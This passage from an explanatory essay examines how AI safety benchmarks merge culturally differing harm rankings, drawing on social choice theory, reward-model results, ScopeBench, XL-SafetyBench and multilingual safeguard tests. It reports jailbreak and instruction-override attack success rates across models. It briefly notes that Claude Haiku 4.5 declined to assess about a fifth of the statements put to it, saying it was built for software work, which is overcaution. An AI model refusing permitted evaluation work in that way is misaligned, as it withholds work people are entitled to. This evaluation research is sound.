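| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly ranks one alternative above another, the result does too | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
| Non-Dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer | One community's ranking, used for everyone |
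| Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives | The order of two alternatives in the result depends only on how the voters order those two | The Borda count, explained below |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters greater than one. An evaluator who merges rankings therefore has to choose which condition to give up.

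AILuminate's ranking of harms violates Weak Pareto, because its category weights would stay equal even if every community considered one category worse than another.

Theorists more often give up Independence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) considers this necessary to avoid giving some voters the power to dictate or veto. Independence also prevents a rule from using clues about how much a difference matters to each person. If X places ten other harms between weapons help and religious insult, while Y places the two next to each other, the difference probably matters more to X. But this clue depends on the list of harms, and X's gap would disappear if the designers had left those ten out.

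### The Borda count and preference training

The Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points. In the example with X, Y and Z, each harm gets three points, so the Borda count produces a three-way tie instead of a cycle.

Other rules resolve conflicts differently. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives, here called P, Q and R:

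| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

With these votes, each alternative wins under one of three rules. R wins under the Borda count, with 25 points against 24 for Q and 20 for P. Instant runoff eliminates R, which has the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority cycle (P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P) and drops the narrowest victory, P's over Q, which leaves Q in first place.

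The Borda count matters for AI because developers often use something close to it without choosing to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of chatbot responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The usual formula for the predictions is:

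P(a chosen over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if many people with different preferences make the comparisons, the learned scores rank the responses by Borda count, which they define as a response's average chance of winning against the other responses.

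The reward model fits the data best when its predicted share of wins for each response matches the actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the best-fitting scores must rank responses by their actual share of wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

The share of comparisons an answer wins doesn't measure how much the choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to every other student, because it annoys them. If 20% have low incomes,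 the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet answers that include the information win only 20% of comparisons. In general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Under the Borda count, an option can also lose despite beating every other one head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose three people rank P first, Q second and R third, while two rank Q first, R second and P third. P beats both others by three votes to two, but Q gets 7 points and P only 6. Some would call that a mistake, while others would call Q a sensible compromise because two of the five people rank P last.

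Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they can't give every response an independent score. Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models that calculate the score as a weighted sum of a response's features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that even an optimally trained model of this kind can score response b above response a when everyone preferred a, which the Borda count never does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) investigates whether a more flexible model or better-chosen comparisons can prevent such reversals.

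### Comparing severity numbers between communities

Severity weights contain more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that they avoid Arrow's theorem only if they are comparable between people.

Suppose people in X rate the severity of weapons help, self-harm and religious insult as 60, 30 and 10, while people in Y rate them as 6, 4 and 10. These ratings have the same proportions as the original weights. If an evaluator averages the raw ratings, system A wins narrowly, 3.33 to 3.38, because X's ratings are larger and give it five sixths of the influence. If the evaluator first rescales each community's ratings to add up to 1, system B wins.

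If people in one community give numbers five times as large as people in another, their answers don't show whether they care five times as much or just use bigger numbers. Rescaling each community's answers to a common scale assumes that every community is equally concerned overall. This may be a fair way to give communities an equal say, but it doesn't measure how concerned they are. The Global Burden of Disease study tried to create a shared unit by asking people to compare illness with death, but many respondents found the comparison too difficult.

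Asking people to grade harms instead of ranking them can also avoid Arrow's result. If an odd number of people grade each harm as, say, mild, serious or grave, ranking the harms by their median grades satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. A translation that makes "serious" sound slightly worse would therefore matter here too, because it could change people's thresholds for that grade.

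If the numbers are comparable, an evaluator can average them or judge each system by the community it serves worst. Averaging requires that one point in X means as much as one point in Y, while judging by the worst-served community requires that a score of 6.0 in Y really is worse than a score of 3.5 in X.

### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark with many tests has to merge their results even if everyone agrees on the tests' weights. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election in which the tests are the voters and the AI models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average numerical scores, while others merge the rankings from each test and are therefore subject to the limits described by Arrow's theorem.

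Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks of the first type and eleven of the second, and found that the more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the models, the more an irrelevant change altered the final ranking. *BenchBench* (2024), Social Foundations of Computation's software for this analysis, describes irrelevant changes as things like adding weak models or changing the metric in ways that shouldn't matter. A worldwide safety metric should cover varied harms and communities, so its ranking is likely to be unstable. Removing the variety would be a poor remedy, because twelve nearly identical tests would give a stable ranking but little information.

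Gordienko and colleagues show how this instability arises. They ranked 15 models on world history by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, which amounts to a Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, the least accurate model, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, also ranks models by a Borda count, with each task as a voter.

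Developers could exploit this. X ranks system A first and B second, Y ranks B first and A second, and both rank a hypothetical system C last. By the Borda count, A and B tie with three points each. B's developer could then submit a slightly worse copy of B, which fails on 5% of weapons requests, 4% of self-harm requests and 3% of religious ones. X would rank the copy below both A and B, but Y would rank it between them. B would then have five points and A four, so B would win. Conitzer and colleagues call such near-duplicates clones and warn that the Borda count is badly vulnerable to them.

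This trick doesn't work on majority voting. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that adding a third model doesn't change how many tests favour one model over another. A and B would still be tied, with one community favouring each.

If majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. In a test on 80 datasets from OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full list of models.

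A shortlist should not consist only of the majority's favourites. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises this problem for LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' comparisons of their answers. Suppose 60% of users like three chatbots equally and dislike three others, while the remaining 40% feel the opposite. The majority's favourites win more comparisons and take the top three places, so a minority user who tries only those three will find nothing suitable. A list that included some of each large group's favourites would serve more people.

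### Averages, worst scores and dominance

Suppose system C fails on 5% of weapons requests, 4% of self-harm requests and 11% of religious ones. Lower scores are safer:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With X's weights | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| With Y's weights | 6.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Average of the two | 4.4 | 3.15 | 6.55 |
| Worse of the two | 6.0 | 3.5 | 7.8 |

Averaging the weights favours B unless Y gets less than about 18% of the say, so the result depends on a decision about how much say each community gets. If the two communities had equal populations, each might get half. If X had nine times as many people as Y, a say in proportion to population would give Y 10%, and A would win. The average also hides that A serves one community more than twice as well as the other.

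Communities can influence an average by exaggerating. If X claimed to care only about weapons help, A would win as long as Y had less than about 38% of the say, instead of 18%. A median is harder to manipulate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person would honestly rate a response 3 out of 10, and two others rate it 6. By answering 0, the first person can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. However, it would also stay at 6 if the first person's honest rating were 0. Protecting a score from exaggeration can therefore also keep a minority's real objections from affecting it.

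Judging each system by its worse community score also favours B, 3.5 to A's 6.0. This rule protects Y regardless of its size, but it ignores each system's better score. If raters in X found twice as many failures in A, A's score there would rise from 2.8 to 5.6, but its worse score would stay at 6.0. The result also depends on which groups count as communities. A small group with extreme weights can determine a system's score, and if evaluators accepted every possible set of weights, the score would be the system's highest failure rate.

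C fails more often than both A and B on every harm, so it scores worse than either under any set of positive weights, and ranking it last requires no agreement about weights or influence. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every harm and better on at least one. Evaluators can report dominance even when communities disagree completely about severity, as long as they agree on what counts as a failure.

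Dominance often can't rank two systems, as with A and B, and it becomes rarer as the list of harms grows. If two systems' failure rates were unrelated across harms, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three harms but only once in 2,048 cases with AILuminate's twelve categories. Dominance should be more common than that, because a system with a low failure rate on one harm probably has low rates on others. A developer can also easily keep a system from being dominated. If C refused nearly all questions about religion and its insult rate fell to 1%, B would no longer dominate it, and the two would tie at 2.8 with Y's weights.

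### Publishing more than one number

The simplest way to avoid merging is to publish only the rows for X and Y. A buyer in either community can then choose a system directly. Evaluators need weights, and preferably labels, from each community, and they have to decide where one community ends and another begins. A separate score for each cultural zone would still hide most individual disagreement, which occurs within zones. Companies could also advertise only their best score unless evaluators required them to publish every score.

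Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to a group picking a restaurant, where people who disagree strongly can split up. Groups could form by country before people give their opinions, or by opinion afterwards. But a national government that wants one AI system for all its citizens can't split them up so easily, and separate systems may conflict with each other.

An evaluator can also publish the range of scores across all the weights that people accept as reasonable. If these include X's weights, Y's weights and every mixture of the two, A's score ranges from 2.8 to 6.0, B's from 2.8 to 3.5 and C's from 5.3 to 7.8. These ranges can mislead, because A's and C's overlap even though A is safer than C under every set of weights. The evaluator should therefore also publish the range of the difference between two systems. C always scores 1.8 to 2.5 points higher than A, while A is safer than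 B under X's weights but less safe under Y's.

Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. A developer whose system is behind would benefit from a very wide range of weights, because almost any comparison would then be inconclusive, while a developer in the lead would prefer a range narrow enough to exclude the weights under which that system scores worse.

Evaluators could also keep the full distribution of judgements. For the comment about the Catholic Church, they could report that 38% of raters objected and which countries those raters came from, instead of labelling it "safe". This requires many raters per item and information about who they are. Without that information, evaluators can't tell whether a 38% objection rate reflects a divided society, two communities that each agree internally, or careless raters. An interest group could also distort the distribution by registering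 many raters of its own, so evaluators would have to check raters' identities.

Evaluators who use a distribution still need a rule for deciding which system is safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule on training data in which the preferred response was the more helpful one in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They then trained a model to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response, and judged the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution (the 1st percentile). This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in recognising helpful responses fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

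When the same model judged responses without this caution, the rate was 32.1%, so knowing about the disagreement helped only after the researchers decided how to handle it. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions rather than two cultures. With human raters, a rule based on the lowest 1% would let a few strict people control the result.

### Juries and fixed limits

A jury is a small group chosen to judge on behalf of everyone affected. Conitzer and colleagues propose that jurors rank a chatbot's responses and that developers merge the rankings by an openly stated rule before using them in training. Evaluators building a benchmark could merge jurors' rankings of systems, or their severity weights, in the same way. They could select jurors with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, which aim to represent a whole population, or let people elect them.

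Discussion is the main advantage of a jury over a survey. Jurors can learn facts, notice that they misunderstood a question and explain why a harm matters to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is some evidence that deliberation can also bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, which makes majority cycles less likely.

Random selection doesn't protect minorities, however, because the majority can outvote them on a jury just as on a panel of raters. The verdict also doesn't show how divided the jurors were, unless they publish their votes. Whoever selects the jurors or writes their briefing can steer the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues also describe simulated jurors, where a model predicts how particular people would rate a response. That would be cheaper, but in the *PLURIHARMS* study such predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100.

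Evaluators could instead set fixed limits for some harms and weight the rest. With a 3% limit on weapons help, only A passes, so it wins even in Y. With a 5% limit, all three pass, and the scores on the other harms determine the winner. The choice of limit can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of weights.

A limit also ignores differences between systems that pass it. Suppose all three systems pass the 5% limit, and the evaluator compares them only on self-harm and religious insult, keeping the ratio between each community's weights for the two. With X's weights, A scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.0 and B scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75. X now prefers B, although its people care most about weapons help and B fails on it twice as often as A. Counting weapons help both as a limit and in the weighted sum avoids this.

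Setting limits requires wide agreement on which harms deserve them. The eight-country survey found such agreement for child exploitation imagery but not for every harm to children. Developers can also resubmit a system until it passes by chance. With 1,000 test prompts, a system whose true failure rate is 3.5% passes a 3% limit about one time in five, so it will probably pass within a few attempts. Evaluators can prevent this by restricting the number of attempts or requiring a margin below the limit.

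### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI system can respect different values. An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable system adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer about as often as a target population would. These categories describe systems, but each has a counterpart among the ways of reporting a metric's scores.

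Overton pluralism corresponds to publishing the range of scores produced by all reasonable weights. Both require someone to decide what is reasonable, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. Fixed limits are one way to mark what is unreasonable.

Distributional pluralism corresponds to publishing the full distribution of judgements, or to drawing a jury at random. It suits questions of opinion, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two widely used benchmarks that test for it with survey questions. It would work very badly for dangerous requests. If 3% of a population thought a chatbot should explain how to build a bomb, a system that matched the population would explain it to about 3% of the people who asked.

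These properties also need different tests. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark on health questions, measures Overton pluralism by the percentage of relevant values that an answer covers, steerability by how often the answer keeps to the requested perspective, and distributional pluralism by the distance between the system's answers and the population's. A system may score high on steerability without applying the values it was asked to adopt. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well language models followed organisations' decision policies and found that, in one field, models with very different reasoning reached similarly accurate decisions.

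Steerability corresponds to a separate score for each community. A single system that behaved like A for users in X and like B for users in Y would score 2.8 in both places, better than the average score of either A or B. But it would help with weapons twice as often in Y as in X, and someone in Y could use such a weapon against people in X.

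## How benchmarks separate universal norms from local ones

Many people would accept local differences in how a chatbot discusses religion but not in how readily it helps with weapons. To test chatbots by this standard, an evaluator has to decide which norms are universal and which apply only within a particular community.

Scope inflation means imposing a local norm on everyone, and scope deflation means treating a universal protection as local. Chinese etiquette has a rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because it recalls a funeral ritual. A chatbot that told a Brazilian family never to do this at home would be inflating the rule's scope. A chatbot that told a user that whether police may torture a suspect depends on the country's traditions would be deflating the scope of a universal protection. Evaluators can make both errors too. They inflate a norm's scope if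 they count a breach of American manners as a failure in every country, and deflate it if they excuse advice on torture because raters in one country accept it.

### ScopeBench

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, tested 21 language models for both errors. They collected 3,323 norms and labelled 975 of them universal and 2,348 specific to one of 49 countries. The universal norms come from sources such as human rights treaties and existing safety benchmarks, and the local ones from surveys of residents and earlier collections. The models then did four tasks, all in English:

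| Task | What the model had to do | Counted as inflation | Counted as deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Label a norm universal or specific | Labelling a local norm universal | Labelling a universal norm specific |
| Multiple choice | Choose one of four countries, "universal" or "none of the above" | Choosing "universal" for a local norm | Choosing anything else for a universal norm |
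| Yes or no | Say for each of four countries whether the norm is specifically tied to it | Saying yes to any wrong country | Saying yes to any country |
| Statements | Say whether a false claim about a norm is accurate | Accepting that everyone must follow a local norm | Accepting that a universal norm belongs to one culture |

Liang and colleagues also counted a third error, scope displacement, which means crediting a local norm to the wrong country.

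Error rates in the first three tasks varied greatly with the format. Four models show the range:

| Model | Classification: deflation / inflation | Multiple choice: deflation / inflation | Yes or no: deflation / inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% / 3.4% | 19.5% / 5.4% | 0.2% / 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2% / 5.5% | 4.1% / 6.3% | 0.0% / 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8% / 4.2% | 7.7% / 5.1% | 0.1% / 10.1% |
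| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5% / 3.1% | 18.4% / 1.8% | 1.4% / 33.0% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the dominant error reverses with the format, from deflation of up to 70% in classification to inflation of up to 33% in the yes-or-no task. The 70% figure is for GPT-4.1, and the 33% figure is for a different model, Llama 4 Maverick. The dominant error reverses in 14 of the 21 models. The other seven, including all the Llama and Mistral models, already made more inflation errors than deflation errors in classification, though they made few of either.

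The reversal is also partly due to how inflation is defined. A model that links the chopstick taboo to both China and Japan is correct, because the taboo exists in both countries, and it has not labeled the taboo universal. The yes-or-no task would still count this answer as inflation, so models that readily answer yes score badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest inflation rate (3.0%), but it also denied that a norm belonged to its true country 78% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick did so only 34% of the time and had the highest inflation rate. Even human annotators made this error on 8% of the norms they judged.

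The format does matter when the definitions are nearly the same. Offering four countries alongside "universal" raised Llama 4 Maverick's deflation rate from 0.5% to 18.4% and lowered GPT-4.1's from 70.0% to 19.5%. The large gap between the models nearly disappeared, so evaluators using different formats could disagree about whether one model is much better at recognising universal norms.

GPT-4.1's 70% may also result from the wording of the classification prompt. Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one that binds every person whatever their culture. The prompt described it as one that applies broadly across most human societies, which is about how widely a norm is accepted rather than whether it is valid for everyone. A model could therefore label the ban on torture "specific" because many societies have practised torture, without implying that torture is ever acceptable.

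### What counts as a harmful answer

For the last task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 false statements. For each universal norm, it wrote one statement presenting the norm as specific to a single culture. For each local norm, it wrote two, one presenting the norm as binding on everyone and one attributing it to another country in the same region. The tested models said whether each statement was accurate and explained why. GPT-5.5 then classified their answers as appropriate, evasive or harmful.

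Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of harmful answers ranged from 29.0% for o3-mini to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of 25.4% is misleadingly low because it declined to assess about a fifth of the statements, usually on the grounds that it was built for software work.

"Harmful" here means that the model accepted the false statement or gave further wrong guidance about a culture. The rate depended strongly on the kind of statement:

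| False statement | Harmful answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| A universal norm belongs to one culture | 44.3–86.5% |
| A local norm belongs to the wrong country | 41.2–70.9% |
| A local norm binds everyone | 1.8–17.1% |

In every model, 56% to 67% of the harmful answers concerned customs credited to the wrong country. Few people would consider mistaking a Kenyan custom for a Tanzanian one a safety failure comparable to treating torture as a matter of taste. Without the statements about misattributed customs, the range would be about 18% to 37%.

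Some of the "harmful" answers may be correct. Neighbouring countries often share customs, so a statement that moves a custom across a border can be true. The judge's prompt described the supposed error and said that the statement was inaccurate, so the judge would not detect this. Statements about universal norms can also be true. GPT-5.5 was told to present the norm as originating in one culture or unique to it, but "Swedes consider it wrong to torture prisoners" would be a true sentence. How wrong a model is to accept such a statement therefore depends on how firmly GPT-5.5 worded it. Liang and colleagues have published the statements, so people from the countries concerned could check them.

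The choice of judge seems to matter less. GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotators on 87% of 200 answers. Having Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 each rejudge 10,500 answers hardly changed the models' ranking and moved no model's rate by more than 5.8 percentage points. But the judges worked from the same statements and descriptions of the errors, so their agreement can't show whether the statements were false.

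These objections only slightly weaken the finding that models which classified norms accurately were no less likely to give harmful answers (a correlation of 0.09). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classification task didn't involve matching customs to countries, but the correlation is also close to zero if one compares only deflation in the two tasks, using each model's published rates. Llama 4 Maverick labelled 99.5% of universal norms correctly but gave harmful answers to 74% of the statements that tied such norms to one culture. Asking a model to label norms therefore seems a poor way to predict whether it will object when a user gets one wrong.

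### Where the universal norms come from

About two thirds of the universal norms, 647 of 975, come from existing safety and ethics benchmarks, including 113 from HarmBench and 19 from AILuminate. Only 176 come from human rights treaties and similar instruments. Critics say these same benchmarks treat one culture's view of harm as everyone's, which makes the labels partly circular. If ScopeBench included one of the US norms that Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in AILuminate, that norm would count as universal, and a model that recognised it as American would get a deflation error.

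Liang and colleagues had three annotators review each norm. People familiar with a country reviewed its local norms, while people with broad cross-cultural backgrounds reviewed the universal ones. Three people with such broad backgrounds can catch an obviously local rule, but they can't establish that residents of 49 countries would all accept a norm.

The review also removed the hardest cases. Three annotators saw each of 4,345 candidate norms with a proposed label and said whether they agreed. Liang and colleagues dropped 1,022 candidates. Three votes on two labels always produce a majority, so at least two annotators must have rejected the proposed label for each dropped norm, although Liang and colleagues describe these norms as too ambiguous for three people to resolve. Many of the dropped norms they inspected were about hospitality, respect for family and religious food rules, where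 a widely shared value takes a local form.

A worldwide safety metric most needs guidance on contested norms like these. With them excluded, the annotators were unanimous on 97.4% of the remaining norms, so even a perfect score on ScopeBench would be little evidence of how a model handles contested ones. The annotators had also seen the proposed labels, which may partly explain their unanimity. When two people labelled 100 of the remaining norms from scratch, their Cohen's kappa was 0.78 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which implies that they disagreed on about 11.

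Liang and colleagues acknowledge that calling a norm universal takes a position that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute. Annotators' votes can't settle the separate question of whether anyone can justify such a norm to people who reject it.

### Local crimes and local taboos

A universal wrong such as fraud can take a local form. In South Korea, many tenants give their landlord a large deposit, called *jeonse*, which some fraudsters try to steal. An evaluator who merely translated English test prompts would never test for this kind of fraud. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for local forms of serious harm separately from local taboos.

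One benchmark has 5,500 test cases from ten countries, with one main language per country. For each country, 450 prompts are designed to trick a model into helping with serious harm. They cover 50 types of harm, 25 common to all the countries and 25 specific to that country. Another 100 prompts per country are innocent requests that include a breach of local custom as a minor detail, such as a plan in Türkiye that involves throwing away bread. A safe model should refuse the harmful requests but help with the innocent ones and point out the breach of custom.

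Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models and 27 models developed for particular countries. These are the averages across the ten countries for seven of the leading models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Taboos noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
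| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Across the ten leading models, those that resisted attacks better also detected more taboos (a correlation of −0.74 between the two columns). This depends largely on the three models with openly published weights; among the other seven, the correlation is only −0.27. That isn't statistically significant, but with so few models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.75 would be. The two abilities may therefore still be related, but one can't stand in for the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most taboos, three times as many as Grok 4.20, but more attacks succeeded against it.

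The country-specific half of the harm list made surprisingly little difference to the scores. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time for local harms and 44.2% for shared ones, and the ten leading models ranked in the same order on both. This suggests that evaluators can rank systems well using a common list of harms, at least if they adapt the prompts to each country. Choi and colleagues had put local banks, apps and legal terms into the prompts for shared harms too, so directly translated prompts might have produced a different order.

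The ranking changed between countries. Attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against GPT-5.4 on average and in seven of the ten countries, but more often in Germany, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the Emirates, the success rates were 78.4% against Gemini and 63.8% against GPT-5.4, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi who relied on the worldwide average would choose the model that was less safe there. The benchmark has only one language per country, so the cause could be the country or the language. The choice of attacks may also favour some models, since Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on older models from OpenAI and Google.

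The taboo prompts measure whether a model applies its knowledge of a culture, and as in ScopeBench, a model can know a norm without applying it. When Choi and colleagues presented the same breaches as short, direct questions, the ten models recognised 83.2% of them, compared with 49.9% when the breach was a detail in a longer request. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 83.9% on the direct questions to 25.4% on the longer requests.

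The taboo score also can't detect scope inflation. Every prompt contains a breach, so a model that added warnings to every answer would score 100%. Evaluators would need some prompts without a breach, such as the same dinner plan with guests who don't share the taboo. It also isn't always clear how much a breach matters locally. The two native speakers who rated each custom agreed only moderately about how offensive a breach would be (a weighted kappa of 0.50), although all the annotators had university degrees and at least 15 years' residence in the country.

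Some models built for particular countries had low failure rates only because they didn't understand the prompts. Attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded in 8% of cases, far less often than attacks on GPT-5.4. But CroissantLLM detected none of the French taboos, and 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Choi and colleagues report such answers separately from refusals. If a safety metric counts only unsafe answers, models will score better when they fail to understand the question.

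### Scores across languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single failure rate across languages mixes how safe a model is with how hard the language and the individual prompts are.

Combining languages can also hide large changes for particular models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports safety scores for 14 models, both on English prompts alone and on prompts in all four of its languages. Among the 12 models without a perfect score, the average fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all four languages were included. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.65 to 0.53, and its rank fell from sixth to joint tenth. Since a quarter of the combined prompts are in English, its average in the other three languages must be about 0.49. Most multilingual benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide,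 according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

### AILuminate's regional versions

MLCommons' early taxonomy of harms focused on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions, as AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* explains. This is a sensible way to keep the list from growing too broad, because a rule found in most legal systems is unlikely to be one country's custom. But it can miss wrongs that many states permit or commit themselves. MLCommons also limited AILuminate to dangers to users or from users, which its president, Peter Mattson, called product safety in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). That excludes job losses and loss of control over AI systems.

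A version now in development combines text with images. It keeps the twelve hazard categories but adapts them for each region instead of merely translating them, according to MLCommons' *ailuminate multimodal*. Partners in each region write the prompts and decide which answers are appropriate. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) names partners in Singapore, India and South Korea, as well as Microsoft and Google. By March 2026 they had written more than 7,000 prompts for four locales, and MLCommons planned a first release to researchers for that summer.

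In one example from Singapore, a user asks whether a clock would be a good retirement present for a Chinese colleague. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending someone's funeral, so a good answer mentions this. A model that only encouraged the user would fail, although the same answer would be fine if the colleague were Norwegian.

Letting regional partners define good answers makes a benchmark less likely to treat local norms as universal, but it could make it more likely to treat universal norms as local. This matters little for minor conventions, but it would matter a great deal if a partner decided that a chatbot should discourage a user from leaving their religion or reporting a violent husband. To prevent this, MLCommons could let partners add harms and adapt examples but not remove certain protections, though someone would still have to choose those protections.

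Local definitions, like local severity weights, make scores harder to compare between countries, but evaluators can still compare two systems fairly within one country.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models. Their international network has published three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise. The second exercise included a test of safeguards in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this test. Singapore's institute led the work and ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

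The institutes mostly borrowed their list of harms. Of the 699 prompts, 400 came from AILuminate, 251 from a Meta set meant to override a model's instructions, and 48 from a Japanese institute's dataset. The institutes used four of AILuminate's twelve categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property. They left out hate, on which countries are more likely to differ. Each of the four categories had 100 AILuminate prompts, so plagiarism and piracy counted as much as violent crime, although respondents across the eight-country survey considered copyright violations mild.

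The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine other languages and had native speakers check the translations. Each institute then judged the answers in one to three languages using a common guide. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10 to 15% of the English result and usually somewhat below it. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions and strongest for intellectual property.

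Small differences between languages may come from the annotators rather than the models. Different people judged each language, and most languages had few annotators, so a stricter Japanese annotator could make a model look less safe in Japanese. The institutes could measure this effect by having bilingual annotators judge answers in two languages.

Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi are indirect, because a direct no would be impolite. An evaluator who counted only explicit refusals would miss some in those languages. The third exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages and again compared AI judges with human annotators.

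Vij and colleagues conclude that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture rather than just translate them literally. Some translated prompts, for example, kept English names, which made them an unnatural mixture of two languages. But they warn that prompts written from scratch in each language would also be hard to make equivalent. A Korean prompt about *jeonse* fraud and an American one about mortgage fraud may both be realistic, yet one may be easier for a model to recognise as criminal. Evaluators could estimate such differences by giving both prompts to many models in both languages, although a model that fails on *jeonse* in English may never have learned what it is.

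## What disagreement shows about which ranking is right

When people learn that two communities rank dangers differently, they often conclude that each ranking is right for its own community. This is a form of moral relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines as the view that moral truth or justification is relative to a culture or society. If relativism is correct, no set of severity weights is right for everyone, so no worldwide safety metric can have the right weights.

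### The argument from disagreement

The best-known modern argument from moral disagreement comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called it the argument from relativity in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie wrote about moral codes in general. A version for danger rankings, with two more steps to reach relativism, goes like this:

1. Societies, and groups within them, disagree about which harms are worst.
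2. Their different ways of life explain this better than the idea that they are all trying to perceive one correct ranking and mostly perceiving it badly.
3. So there is probably no ranking that is correct independently of a way of life.
4. Some rankings are nevertheless correct.
5. So a ranking can be correct only relative to a community and its way of life.

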